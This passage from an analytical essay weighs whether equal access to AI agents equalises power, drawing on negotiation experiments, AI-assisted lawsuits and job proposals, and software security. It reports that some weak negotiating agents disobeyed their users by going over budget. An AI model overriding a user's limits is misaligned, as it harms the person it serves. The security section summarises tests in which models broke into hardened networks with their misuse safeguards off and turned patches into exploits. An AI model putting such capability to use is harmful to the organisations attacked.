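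People with the weaker model didn't seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of their deals from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, and the average was 4.05 for deals made by Opus and 4.06 for deals made by Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. A modest preference could easily go undetected in such a small group, and a few dollars may not have mattered much to them. But participants saw their results from all four markets before ranking them, whereas someone who sells a bike for $38 in an ordinary market never finds out that another agent would have got $65. Zuckerberg and Krier both expect users to abandon agents that serve them badly, but that requires users to know when they are being served badly.

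Users also couldn't make up for a weak model by telling it to be tough. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but almost entirely because they had set higher asking prices. Once Anthropic controlled for this, aggressive instructions had no significant effect on prices, and they didn't help buyers either.

The volunteers worked for one AI company, traded with colleagues and had little at stake. Both models also came from the same developer. A landlord or a car dealer would have much more reason to look for weaknesses in the other side's agent.

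### Larger purchases and newer models

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had already simulated negotiations over electronics, vehicles and property. They gave the seller's agent a product's retail price and estimated wholesale cost, and the buyer's agent the retail price and a budget. Nine models played both roles, against one another and against themselves. Each negotiation covered one of 50 real products and lasted up to 30 rounds. The buyer's agent had one of five budgets, ranging from 20% below the wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price.

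Zhu and colleagues used negotiations between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest models they tested, as their fair baseline. When one of three weaker models bought from DeepSeek-R1, its user paid 1.1% to 2.1% more than in the baseline. When a weaker model sold to DeepSeek-R1, its user received 6.9% to 14.1% less. These figures come from 39 negotiations that every pair of models completed. The average payment was about $1.4 million, so the figures mostly reflect the most expensive items and are weak evidence about phones.

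Some weak agents also disobeyed their users by going over budget. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, did this in about 12% of cases, compared with 1.7% for DeepSeek-R1, and the problem was worse when the budget was low. But agents with large budgets bargained less hard, and some revealed the budget early and then paid more than the retail price.

The models in that experiment are now old. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between newer models over a supply contract, in which only the buyer knew how much demand to expect. The agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time, which supports Krier's hope that they will find deals. When both models came from the same company, the stronger one won more of the surplus. GPT-5.2 got 52% when it bought from the smaller GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini got 35% when the roles were reversed.

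Between models from different companies, however, the advantage of greater capability was less predictable. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max was among the most capable models in the experiment, but it kept only 27% of the surplus when it sold to the best models from OpenAI and Google. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) suggests one reason why general ability may not be enough. The agents in that study worked out what the other side wanted but didn't reliably use this to their advantage, and the final deals mostly followed the opening offers. In Project Deal, the price of a lab-grown ruby similarly stayed close to the seller's asking price. Opus asked for $60 and sold it for $65 after several buyers competed, while Haiku asked for $40 and got $35.

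Better information can even put an agent at a disadvantage. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), when only the seller's agent was fully informed, the buyer got more than half of the surplus with all five models tested. When only the buyer's agent was informed, the seller did better. Game theory predicts the opposite. Some of the gaps in agents' results may therefore come from odd behavior that developers could train away, so a ranking of today's agents may soon be out of date.

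Some evidence also suggests that instructions matter more than they did in Project Deal. Liang and Xu told each agent how costly delay would be, and this affected the division of the surplus more than anything else they varied. In negotiations between the two OpenAI models, buyers got about 67% of the surplus when their agent was the more patient one and about 26% when the seller's was. A user in a hurry could tell their agent to bargain as if there were plenty of time.

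In *Agentic Interactions* (2025), Imas, Lee and Misra asked people to write instructions for agents that would buy and sell for them. The results varied at least as much as when people negotiated in person, and the differences depended on who had written the instructions. They call the ability to get an agent to pursue one's objectives "machine fluency" and think it could become a new source of inequality (quoted in Marginal Revolution, *Agentic interactions*, 2025). Anthropic tested only whether asking for aggressive bargaining helped, which may be one of the less useful instructions to give an agent.

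### Availability, quality and quantity

Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic Inequality* that people's agents can be unequal in availability, quality and quantity. A tenant negotiating a rent increase may be at a disadvantage in any of these.

Availability is whether she can use an agent. A company has to offer one where she lives, at a price she can afford and in a language she speaks, and she needs to know how to use it. Quality includes the agent's intelligence, speed, reliability, temperament and tools. If the landlord's agent can search a private database of recent rents and hers can't, the landlord has an advantage even if the two agents are equally intelligent. Quantity is how many agents each side can run. The landlord might have one agent for each tenant and a dozen more looking for replacement tenants.

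Sharp and colleagues compare running many agents to directing a workforce. Several modest agents can sometimes outperform a single better one, although adding copies of the same agent soon helps little. Zuckerberg's argument for giving everyone superintelligence depends on people having comparable agents, and they wouldn't if one side could afford a thousand times as many, even if all the agents were equally good.

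Sharp and colleagues don't think agents must widen inequality, even though agents compete directly with one another. Agents could give poorer people expert help that only the rich can buy today. But people with few alternatives are likely to depend on their agents most, so they will suffer more when an agent fails or its provider withdraws it.

### A public agent, a matched agent or an equal budget

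Krier would guarantee everyone a basic agent, much as public defenders guarantee everyone a lawyer. Governments or charities could hand out vouchers, or give each person an allowance of computing power to spend as they like, so that no official would have to decide which uses were essential. Sharp and colleagues discuss a similar idea, "universal basic agency", which treats an agent as what the philosopher John Rawls called a primary good, something useful whatever a person wants from life.

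A public agent of middling quality could protect people from most bargains that would lose them money. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19% of negotiations, while the middle group did so in only 0.6%. Such an agent would have much less effect on how the two sides divide a surplus, since the landlord could still buy a better one.

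Krier expects agents to become so cheap that this won't matter, and points out that a billionaire's phone is no more powerful than anyone else's. But agents, unlike phones, bargain with one another, and a billionaire can run far more of them than a tenant can. Sharp and colleagues also warn that a single government provider could lock people in and weaken competition. There would also be a conflict of interest if someone appealing against the loss of a state benefit had to rely on a state-supplied agent.

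A marketplace could instead match agents of similar ability, or require both sides to use the same model. This wouldn't necessarily divide the surplus equally, although Zhu and colleagues treat it as fair in their baseline. When Liang and Xu had each company's best model negotiate with a copy of itself, buyers got 38% of the surplus with OpenAI's model, 54% with Google's and 91% with Alibaba's. Whoever chose the model for a marketplace would therefore favour either buyers or sellers, perhaps without knowing which. Matching would also be hard to enforce, because a trader could consult a stronger agent in private and pass on its advice.

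In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose equalising people's budgets rather than their agents. They draw on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who thought that resources could be shared fairly by auctioning them among people with equal means. Everyone would receive the same amount of a special currency, which their agents would use to bid for shared resources such as computing power, datasets and priority in a queue. In the auction that Meta plans, by contrast, people would bid with their own money.

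The result counts as fair if it passes Dworkin's envy test: nobody would rather have someone else's purchases and leftover currency than their own. Suppose Ana and Ben each receive 100 credits. Ana has a deadline tonight, so her agent pays 70 for immediate computing power. Ben's agent pays 40 for access to a dataset for his research, leaving him 60 credits to Ana's 30. Ana wouldn't swap with Ben, because she would miss her deadline, and Ben wouldn't swap with Ana, because he has no use for computing power tonight. The result passes the test, and nobody had to judge whether Ana's deadline was more important than Ben's research.

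Tomašev and colleagues warn that the auction they propose would leave out people who have no agent or don't want one, and that more capable agents might bid more cleverly or get more out of what they won. The envy test can miss this last problem. If Ben's agent can do twice as much as Ana's with an hour of computing power, Ana may still not want Ben's share, since her own agent couldn't make full use of it. Neither would then envy the other's purchases, even though Ben has much more effective power.

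The currency would also need protection. If people could sell their credits, those short of rent money would sell theirs to the rich, much as Krier's farmer sells his rights to the factory. If they couldn't, the credits would only buy what was in the common pool, and someone would have to decide what belonged there. The proposal seems most promising where something is already shared, such as a university's computers. It would do little for the tenant, because her landlord's flats aren't in the pool.

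### Agents that bargain with platforms

A person with a weak agent may still be better off than a person with none. Neither Anthropic nor Zhu and colleagues compared agents with people who bargained for themselves, so their experiments show how much worse users do with a weaker agent than with a stronger one, but not whether they would do better without an agent.

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) compares LLM agents with people in an earlier experiment. The agents traded in simulated markets for expert services, such as repairs, in which customers can't tell what they need. Agent consumers almost always kept more of the surplus than human consumers had, and prices were often much lower. But selfish experts still cheated in most cases, sometimes nearly every time, and one seller tended to take a much larger share of the trade.

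Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, argue that personal agents could shift power from online platforms to their users. An agent can compare prices across many sites, challenge an unfair charge, cancel a forgotten subscription, make it easier to leave a platform, and find other customers with the same complaint. These jobs mostly take time and persistence, which even a modest agent can supply, so this work could help people whose agents would do badly in a negotiation with a better one.

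Platforms can respond by blocking agents. Many ban automated access in their terms of service, and X's head of product has threatened to ban people who experiment with it. In Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI company, a preliminary injunction points towards a rule that an agent needs permission from the platform as well as from its user. Pattison and colleagues think users should normally be free to delegate anything they may do themselves. They would let platforms restrict agents only to address concrete risks, such as fraud or overloaded servers, and only as far as necessary. These risks are real. Some platforms told them that an agent answering a single question may generate 20 times as much traffic as a person. Andrew's gym also had good reason to want some control over what agents did to its other customers.

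Pattison and colleagues also want agents to identify themselves, so that platforms can tell them apart from malicious bots. This might cost users a little money. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026) found that in agreements between two players, players labelled "human" earned about seven pence more than those labelled "AI". The gap also appeared when the label described the AI as someone's delegate.

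Users would lose more if a platform shut out every agent except its own, as Pattison and colleagues fear one may. A shopper would then have to ask for a refund through an agent that worked for the shop.

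## Lawsuits and job applications when everyone has help writing them

The negotiation experiments mostly compared people whose agents differed in quality. In Zuckerberg's thought experiment about superintelligent lawyers, everyone has the same help. Lawsuits and job applications already come fairly close to this, because anyone with an internet connection can ask a chatbot to draft either, and many people now do.

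In lawsuits and job applications, one person's success usually means someone else's disappointment. A well-written document is therefore partly a positional good, meaning that its value depends on how it compares with other people's. The economist Fred Hirsch, who coined the term in 1976, compared the pursuit of such goods to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better. Giving everyone the same help with writing can have other effects too.

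If 100 people apply for one job and AI improves all their letters equally, the employer ranks them as before. But since a letter now takes seconds to write, another 400 people may apply, and an employer with one free afternoon will leave most of the letters unread. This also hurts applicants who never used AI. The employer may also have relied on the letters to judge who was careful and keen. If every letter now looks careful, the employer can no longer tell, and the job may go to someone who will do it badly.

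When applicants' gains from having help cancel out, effort may be wasted, but the same person gets the job. Congestion and the loss of information can change who gets it, and they also make work harder for the people who read the letters.

### More lawsuits without lawyers

*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examines more than 4.5 million civil cases in US federal courts, excluding those brought by prisoners. For two decades, people without lawyers appeared in about 11% of these cases, even during the Great Recession. The share began to climb in fiscal 2024 and reached 16.8% in fiscal 2025, while the number of cases with lawyers did not fall. Nearly all the growth came from self-represented plaintiffs, whose numbers almost doubled. The number of self-represented defendants fell somewhat.

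By spring 2025, self-represented cases were adding 158% more docket entries (filings, orders and hearings) per court in their first 180 days than before generative AI. Entries per case rose by 38%, which implies that the number of cases rose by about 87% and accounted for most of the increase. The table gives some of Shah and Levy's other figures.

| Federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' | Before generative AI | After |
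|---|---|---|
| Self-represented cases per year | 23,210 | 41,490 (fiscal 2025) |
| Early docket entries per self-represented case | 16.9 | 23.3 (spring 2025) |
| Early docket entries per case with lawyers | 18.2 | 22.5 (spring 2025) |
| How self-represented cases ended, if within 180 days: | | |
| Judge dismissed the case | 60% | 63% |
| Parties settled | 20% | 23% |
| Self-represented side lost | 19% | 13% |
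| Self-represented side won | Under 1% | Under 1% |

Cases with lawyers also produced 23% more paperwork per case. These figures are what one would expect early in the arms race that Shah and Levy warn about, in which both sides file more and more while judges resolve no more disputes. But the figures come from separate lawsuits, so they don't show opponents in the same dispute driving each other to file more. Self-represented cases took about as long as before the pandemic and ended in much the same ways.

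To check whether AI was involved, Shah and Levy ran an AI-text detector on 200 randomly chosen complaints, the documents that start lawsuits, from each year since 2019. The detector flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, 1% of those from 2023, and 18% of those from early 2026. Some of these complaints came from lawyers, and the archive holds relatively few from people without a lawyer, so the 18% figure doesn't measure how many self-represented plaintiffs use AI.

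This evidence doesn't prove that AI caused the surge, and Shah and Levy don't claim it does. Everyone gained access to chatbots at about the same time, so they could compare recent years only with earlier ones. But the pattern fits that explanation well. Self-representation grew most in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where the main task is to tell a story clearly, and hardly at all in patent or securities cases. In all but six states, people filed more self-represented cases in fiscal 2025 than in any year before generative AI.

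Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, add prisoners' petitions in the same districts as a comparison group. Between fiscal 2022 and 2025, the self-represented share rose by 6.6 percentage points more in other cases than in prisoners' petitions, or 5.7 points after an adjustment for earlier trends. Prisoners are an awkward comparison because about nine in ten already represented themselves, so their share had little room to rise. But the difference remains when Zhang and colleagues measure odds instead of percentages. They also found no increase in California's small claims courts, where a claim is a one-page form. That would make sense if AI helps mainly by making longer documents easier to write.

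AI therefore probably explains a good part of the surge, but these studies can't establish how much. They also mostly cover federal courts, while state and local courts hear more than 90% of American cases.

### A hearing, but seldom a win

Someone who can now file a complaint has gained access to the courts, but that access gives them little effective power unless filing gets them something they want.

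*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) compared complaints that looked AI-written with others that self-represented plaintiffs filed in the same period. It identified the AI-looking complaints by their similar sentence lengths, varied vocabulary, and use of words that chatbots overuse. These complaints cited more law, typically 6.0 sources per thousand words against 4.4 in the others. But courts dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others. Nearly half ended before the defendant answered. Plaintiffs won 3 of the 47 AI-flagged cases that reached a clear judgment and 28 of the 333 others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

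The study doesn't establish that AI made these complaints worse. Style is an imperfect guide to who used a chatbot, and AI may have brought in people whose cases were weaker to begin with. Someone who would never have paid a lawyer to pursue a doubtful claim may well pursue it when drafting is free. Cohen-Sasson also suggests that chatbots may encourage weak claims by agreeing with their users, and that they are better at supplying citations than at setting out the specific facts that federal courts require. The study can't separate these explanations. It also covers only finished cases, which leaves out many recent ones.

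The higher dismissal rate is compatible with Shah and Levy's finding that outcomes barely changed overall. AI-flagged complaints made up about 18% of the finished cases Cohen-Sasson compared, so a dismissal rate 7.5 points higher among them would raise the overall rate by little more than one point.

Even if the success rate stays the same, more lawsuits mean more successes. Before generative AI, about 390 self-represented cases per quarter settled within 180 days. Shah and Levy counted more than 900 per quarter by spring 2025. The court records don't include the value of these settlements, but the plaintiffs presumably preferred them to nothing. Cohen-Sasson adds that being heard by a judge is worth something even to people who lose.

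Many of these plaintiffs seem to be new to the courts. Of the AI-flagged complaints, 79% came from people who had not appeared earlier in the sample, compared with 70% of the others. The evidence that AI has particularly helped the poor is weaker. The share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver fell from 42% to 36%, but the number with waivers still rose by roughly 30% because so many more people filed.

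The new plaintiffs don't appear to be people who stopped paying for lawyers. Zhang and colleagues report that household spending on legal services in 2025 was 12% above its pre-pandemic trend. Spending was already above trend before ChatGPT existed, so the increase can't be credited to AI, but there is no sign of a collapse. At the expensive end of the market, revenue at the 100 highest-earning US law firms rose by 13% in 2025, while billable hours at 50 of them rose by only 0.1%. Clients with a lot at stake evidently still think it is worth paying for better help than everyone has.

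The extra lawsuits may hurt other people who need a judge. In 404 Media's *People Using AI to Represent Themselves in Court Are Clogging the System*, Levy describes a trade-off in which more people can get into court but waits may be longer. So far, waits have not visibly grown. But only Congress can add federal judges, and it has added few for decades. Judges may be working harder or giving each filing less attention, and neither would show up in the length of cases.

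Government agencies may also struggle, because suing them now costs less but responding does not. Shah and Levy expect this in appeals over benefits, among other areas. In Cohen-Sasson's data, however, the self-represented share of Social Security cases fell. Zhang and colleagues point out that representatives whose fees are capped by law handle most of those claims, so claimants had less need of a chatbot.

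### Why a tailored application used to mean something

Lawsuits are a clearer example of congestion than of lost information, because a judge is supposed to decide on the facts and the law, regardless of how much effort went into the complaint. Employers have more reason to care how much effort an applicant put in.

On Freelancer.com, clients hire programmers and other workers for short jobs, and applicants send a written proposal with a price. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied 2.7 million applications for small coding jobs there between 2021 and 2024. They used a language model to grade how closely each proposal fitted the job, and click records to estimate how long the applicant spent on it.

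Before ChatGPT, applicants who spent longer on their proposals tailored them better and were also more likely to do the job well if they got it. Clients behaved as if they knew this. On jobs with budgets of only $30 to $250, a proposal that was better tailored by one standard deviation improved the applicant's chances as much as a $26 price cut.

Economists call this costly signalling, a theory Michael Spence set out in 1973. A task that takes effort can be a reliable sign of ability if it is easier for able people. Suppose a tailored proposal is worth $10 to any programmer because it improves their chances of getting the job. A skilled programmer quickly understands the job and can write one with $5 worth of effort. A less skilled programmer would need $15 worth, so they won't write one. A client who knows nothing about code can then pick out the skilled programmer by looking for the tailored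 proposal. If AI reduces the effort to a few cents' worth for both programmers, both will send one, and the client can't tell them apart, even if everything in both proposals is true.

By spring 2024, a given improvement in tailoring a proposal was worth less to employers on Freelancer.com than before, about as much as a $15 lower price. It also no longer predicted whether the applicant would complete the job successfully. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones had taken less time to write.

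ChatGPT may have changed the market in other ways too, for instance by making programmers more productive. To isolate the effect of losing information, Galdin and Silbert modeled the market as it was before ChatGPT and simulated it without written proposals. Clients could still see prices, reviews and other basic facts about each applicant. The simulated clients hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Total surplus, the combined gains of workers and clients, fell by 1%.

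Able workers lost partly because clients could no longer recognise them. Reviews and other visible facts explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. Able workers also tended to have higher costs, which put them at a disadvantage once clients chose mainly on price. Average wages fell by about 5%, which roughly compensated clients for hiring less able workers. Workers as a group lost 4% of their surplus, even though they no longer had to spend time on proposals. Total surplus therefore changed little, although there was a large change in who got the work.

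The simulation is an extreme case because it removes everything clients could learn from a proposal and gives them no new way to judge applicants. In practice, clients still gave tailoring some weight in spring 2024.

The real market also became more crowded, with average applications per job rising from 29 before ChatGPT to 63 afterwards. The number that clients seriously considered rose only from 12 to about 17. An application's chance of success fell by 55%, almost exactly as expected when more than twice as many applications compete for each job. AI may not have caused all of this, since the number of people applying also grew.

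### How clients responded

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2026) studies the same site around April 2023, when members on its more expensive plans got a button that writes a proposal. The tool helped most with the proposals of people who had previously written generic ones. Access may have increased members' replies from clients by about 5%, though that estimate is fragile. Across the whole site, the share of jobs that led to an interview didn't change, which is roughly what we would expect if the tool helped some applicants at the expense of others.

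After the launch, the link between tailoring and getting a reply weakened by 52%. It weakened by 70% for proposals from the AI tool and by 36% for proposals that didn't use it. People who kept writing their own proposals therefore gained less from tailoring them because other people had AI, although some who didn't use the tool may have been using ChatGPT. Clients who had hired on the site before discounted tailoring more than those who hadn't, perhaps because they noticed the change more easily.

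When deciding whom to contact, clients gave 22% more weight to a worker's record of past jobs and reviews, which AI couldn't write. Cui and colleagues found no change in wages or in the share of jobs that clients filled and workers completed. These findings are a good reason to doubt that the market will suffer as much as Galdin and Silbert's simulation implies, because clients can replace one source of information with another.

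But the study covers only about five months after the launch, and stable averages don't show whether the best applicants still got the jobs. Relying on past work also favours people who already have a work record. Over the longer period that Galdin and Silbert studied, the share of applications from people who had never won a job on the site rose from 13% to 21%, just as clients had begun to care more about experience. Cui and colleagues expect worse effects in markets where such records are rare, such as university admissions and first jobs.

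Some of an applicant's effort may still show in an AI-written proposal. Applicants submitted more than three-quarters of these proposals within a minute. When the same person spent about three minutes longer on a proposal, their chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, compared with an average chance of 0.44%. The editing may have improved the proposals, or people may have spent longer on jobs that suited them.

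### What far better assistants would change

Some of the trouble in the courts comes from the limits of today's AI. 404 Media mentions a database of 1,353 cases of AI misuse in court, 804 of which involved people without lawyers. Zhang and colleagues report that on one demanding test of legal work in October 2026, the best system met every requirement in only about a quarter of the tasks.

A much better assistant would check that a plaintiff had chosen the right court, ask for missing facts and explain when a claim was hopeless. People with good claims would then be less likely to lose because of a badly drafted complaint. This would greatly increase the effective power of anyone who can't afford a lawyer, even if their opponents had equally good help.

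Better advice wouldn't necessarily reduce congestion, however. Filing a federal civil case costs $405, and a 3% chance of a $20,000 settlement is worth $600 on average. An assistant that served its user well might therefore recommend filing, while warning that the claim would probably fail. The judge's time doesn't affect the decision, because the plaintiff doesn't pay for it. A higher fee would discourage such claims, but it would also shut out some people who can sue only because drafting has become cheap.

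Courts could increase their capacity instead. Shah and Levy suggest sending simple cases to magistrate judges, or to a new lower court that would sort them mostly with AI. They also suggest relaxing the current guidance, which bars federal judges from using AI to draft opinions. Levy would let AI do the routine work but leave the judging to humans. Congestion would then ease, though it could return if disputes that need a human decision kept growing in number. Cohen-Sasson points out that courts are also likely to adopt AI more slowly than plaintiffs, because they have to satisfy rules about procurement, ethics and reliability.

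When 63 people apply for one job, only one can get it however good their AI assistants are, so much of the benefit in hiring will always cancel out. Lawsuits are different, because better arguments on both sides might help a judge reach the right answer. With good assistants, the two sides might also agree on what a claim was worth and settle it before anyone filed. The court studies don't record which sides in a dispute used AI, so they can't be used to test either possibility.

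The loss of information could get worse. If an assistant's first draft were perfect, three more minutes of editing would no longer matter. Galdin and Silbert distinguish between writing to persuade and writing to inform. Workers have good reason to be open about which kind of job they want when jobs are plentiful, and AI can help them explain it. But when dozens of people want the same job, each has a reason to look like the ideal applicant, and a better assistant will help all of them do that.

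Employers can respond by relying less on what applicants write. Galdin and Silbert suggest short trial jobs and screening methods that applicants can't game with AI, although such methods will be harder to find as AI improves. Trial jobs seem more promising, particularly for newcomers, because they let people show what they can do without a track record.

Another option is to limit how many applications each person can send. Someone who could apply for only six jobs a month would choose carefully, so applying would be a sign of interest, and employers would have fewer applications to read. Freelancer.com had this limit for free members in 2023, but it also sold an allowance of 100 applications for $8.95 a month. An equal limit would reduce each person's freedom to apply, but each application would be more likely to be read.

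## Software security: does wide access favour attackers or defenders?

When both sides in a lawsuit get better help, the effects may cancel out. The tasks of software attackers and defenders differ more, so equal help could favour one side. Zuckerberg expects it to favour defenders.

Whether he is right depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning how hard it is to cause harm with a technology compared with preventing it. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that people use the term for different things, including what each side has to spend, how difficult attacks are and how much damage they do. These measures can give different results, since an attack may be cheap and easy but do little damage.

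### A system with 100 flaws

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines how the balance between attackers and defenders changes when both invest more. Giving everyone a better AI model has a similar effect to increasing both sides' investment, because it lets both find more flaws for the same effort.

In their model, a system has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random, and the defender, meaning everyone with an interest in fixing the system, finds D of them at random. The attacker can use a flaw only if the defender hasn't found it. On average, the number of usable flaws is

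A × (N − D) / N

where neither A nor D can be larger than N. Suppose there are 100 flaws. If each side finds ten, the attacker can expect to have nine that the defender missed. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25. Beyond that point, further searching helps the defender. At 90 each the attacker is back to nine, and at 100 each the attacker has none.

When attackers and defenders first invest in finding software flaws, attackers benefit because two people who each find a few flaws will seldom find the same ones. As both sides invest more, defenders benefit because they have few flaws left to miss. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions, where a large enough army can cover the whole border. They don't expect it everywhere. If two navies both keep adding missiles, more will probably get through, because interceptors can't form a solid wall around a ship.

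Averages can make the defender look safer than they are, because an attacker may need only one flaw. If the defender has found 90 of 100 flaws and the attacker finds only ten, the attacker will have one usable flaw on average, and about a two-in-three chance of at least one.

Automated tools could help defenders if they tend to find the same flaws whoever runs them. In the extreme case, where attackers and defenders run the same model in the same way, attackers would find nothing that defenders hadn't also found. This is probably the best theoretical argument for giving everyone the same tools. But this argument assumes that nobody adds new flaws and that a flaw is harmless as soon as a defender finds it. In practice, somebody also has to write a fix, and everyone who uses the software has to install it.

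### Breaking into a hardened network

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network, Zero Energy, to test whether AI could break into a well-designed system. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network had been through a security review and contained no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth run, and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

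Progress had been fast. Earlier in the year, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to get all the way through an easier AISI network, and it did so in only three of ten attempts.

The test conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the models a head start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) concludes that the result doesn't show that a user of the public version could break into a real company. That seems right, but many small organisations have no security team watching either. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations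 to reassess their resilience now.

Real products seem to be harder targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware in which GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% and 17%. Neither solved any in the most difficult category.

All these tests measured attack. A company could pay for a similar attack on its own network to find its weaknesses, and at $50 a small firm could afford one every month. Whether the firm ended up safer would depend on how quickly it fixed what it found.

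### More flaws found than fixed

Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded vulnerabilities, and that share has barely changed.

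The low share means that any one flaw is unlikely to be exploited, but the total can still rise. If the share stays the same while the number of flaws more than doubles, the number that attackers exploit also more than doubles, in this case from under 700 to about 1,400. But flaws usually get into the records because someone reported them, so the surge is also a sign that defenders are at work.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing shows what happens after AI finds a flaw. Since April 2026, the company has given selected organisations early access to its strongest models so that they can secure their own software. It also searches for flaws in open-source software, which anyone can read and volunteers often maintain, and keeps a public ledger of the results.

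Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that in early November VulnCheck counted 217 flaws listed as fixed in that ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Anthropic's own dashboard shows more fixes for the same date, with 629 flaws patched out of 5,087 reported (Anthropic, 2026).

*Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the figure of 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered Anthropic's report, while 217 counts only the entries that the ledger marks "fixed". The higher figure better reflects how many flaws maintainers have fixed. Neither includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and quietly fix in their own products. Cornelißen also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may explain its harsh tone.

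Even on Anthropic's count, maintainers had fixed only about one in eight reported flaws. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quotes figures for May of 97 patched out of 1,596. The proportion fixed roughly doubled in five months, but the number of reported flaws still waiting for a fix rose from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

Anthropic says AI has made software flaws much easier to find, so the bottleneck is people's capacity to check, report and patch them. Checking alone can take up a lot of a volunteer's time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. By early November he had analysed 34 and found that 19 of those weren't vulnerabilities. Anthropic has sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked to receive everything, so they do the checking instead of the company.

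A small change to Garfinkel and Dafoe's model shows how much slow repair matters. Suppose each side finds a share x of the N flaws, and defenders fix a share f of those they find. The attacker can then use

N × x × (1 − fx)

flaws on average. The table gives the results for a system with 100 flaws.

| Flaws each side finds | Usable if defenders fix all they find | Usable if they fix four in five | Usable if they fix one in eight |
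|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 50 | 25 | 30 | 46.9 |
| 90 | 9 | 25.2 | 79.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 20 | 87.5 |

More searching helps defenders only once x exceeds 1/(2f). If defenders fix at most half of the flaws they find (f ≤ 1/2), this threshold is at least 1, which x cannot exceed, so every improvement in finding flaws helps attackers.

The one-in-eight share will rise because many of the reports were recent. Small-scale efforts can also do much better. Cornelißen's scanning project has reported 120 flaws in 15 open-source projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of the flaws. The project checks every finding and prepares evidence for it before reporting it, which takes time and limits how many it can report.

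AI could raise the share by weeding out false reports and drafting patches. At present, that would help defenders more than further improvement in finding flaws. But a maintainer still has to trust a patch before releasing it to users, and a careless patch may add a new flaw.

### The PHP emergency

Most of the world's websites use the programming language PHP. On October 21, 2026, PHP's developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that researchers had found with AI. News of the flaws had already leaked. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) reports that the first apparent attempt to exploit them reached its decoy servers about 16 hours before the fixes came out.

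*PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes how organisations around the world rushed to update. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found that some attacks had worked, but none on the large scale people had feared.

Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether this was a real emergency or an overreaction. The small number of attacks could mean either that the danger was exaggerated or that the rush to update worked. OffSeq recorded attempts from only nine internet addresses in the first two days, which suggests that attackers moved more slowly than many people expected. But OffSeq watched only a small group of servers.

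According to Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, a small team of PHP maintainers had known of the bug for two years. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, the flaw would have counted as closed throughout that time, although any attacker who found it could have used it. Wider access to AI may therefore have done some good by making it harder to leave a known flaw unfixed.

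In late November, after the emergency fixes, Arghire (2026) reported in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* that a further flaw had reopened the problem. People who had updated promptly in October had to update again.

Publishing a fix can also help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that tracks models anyone can download, includes an October experiment with one of them, GLM 5.3. The model turned fixes for Firefox into working attacks before the fixes reached users. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

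An attacker with such a model can wait for defenders to find flaws rather than search for them. Every day between publishing a fix and installing it then becomes dangerous. Moody's found that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch, Infosecurity Magazine reported in October.

### How long a head start lasts

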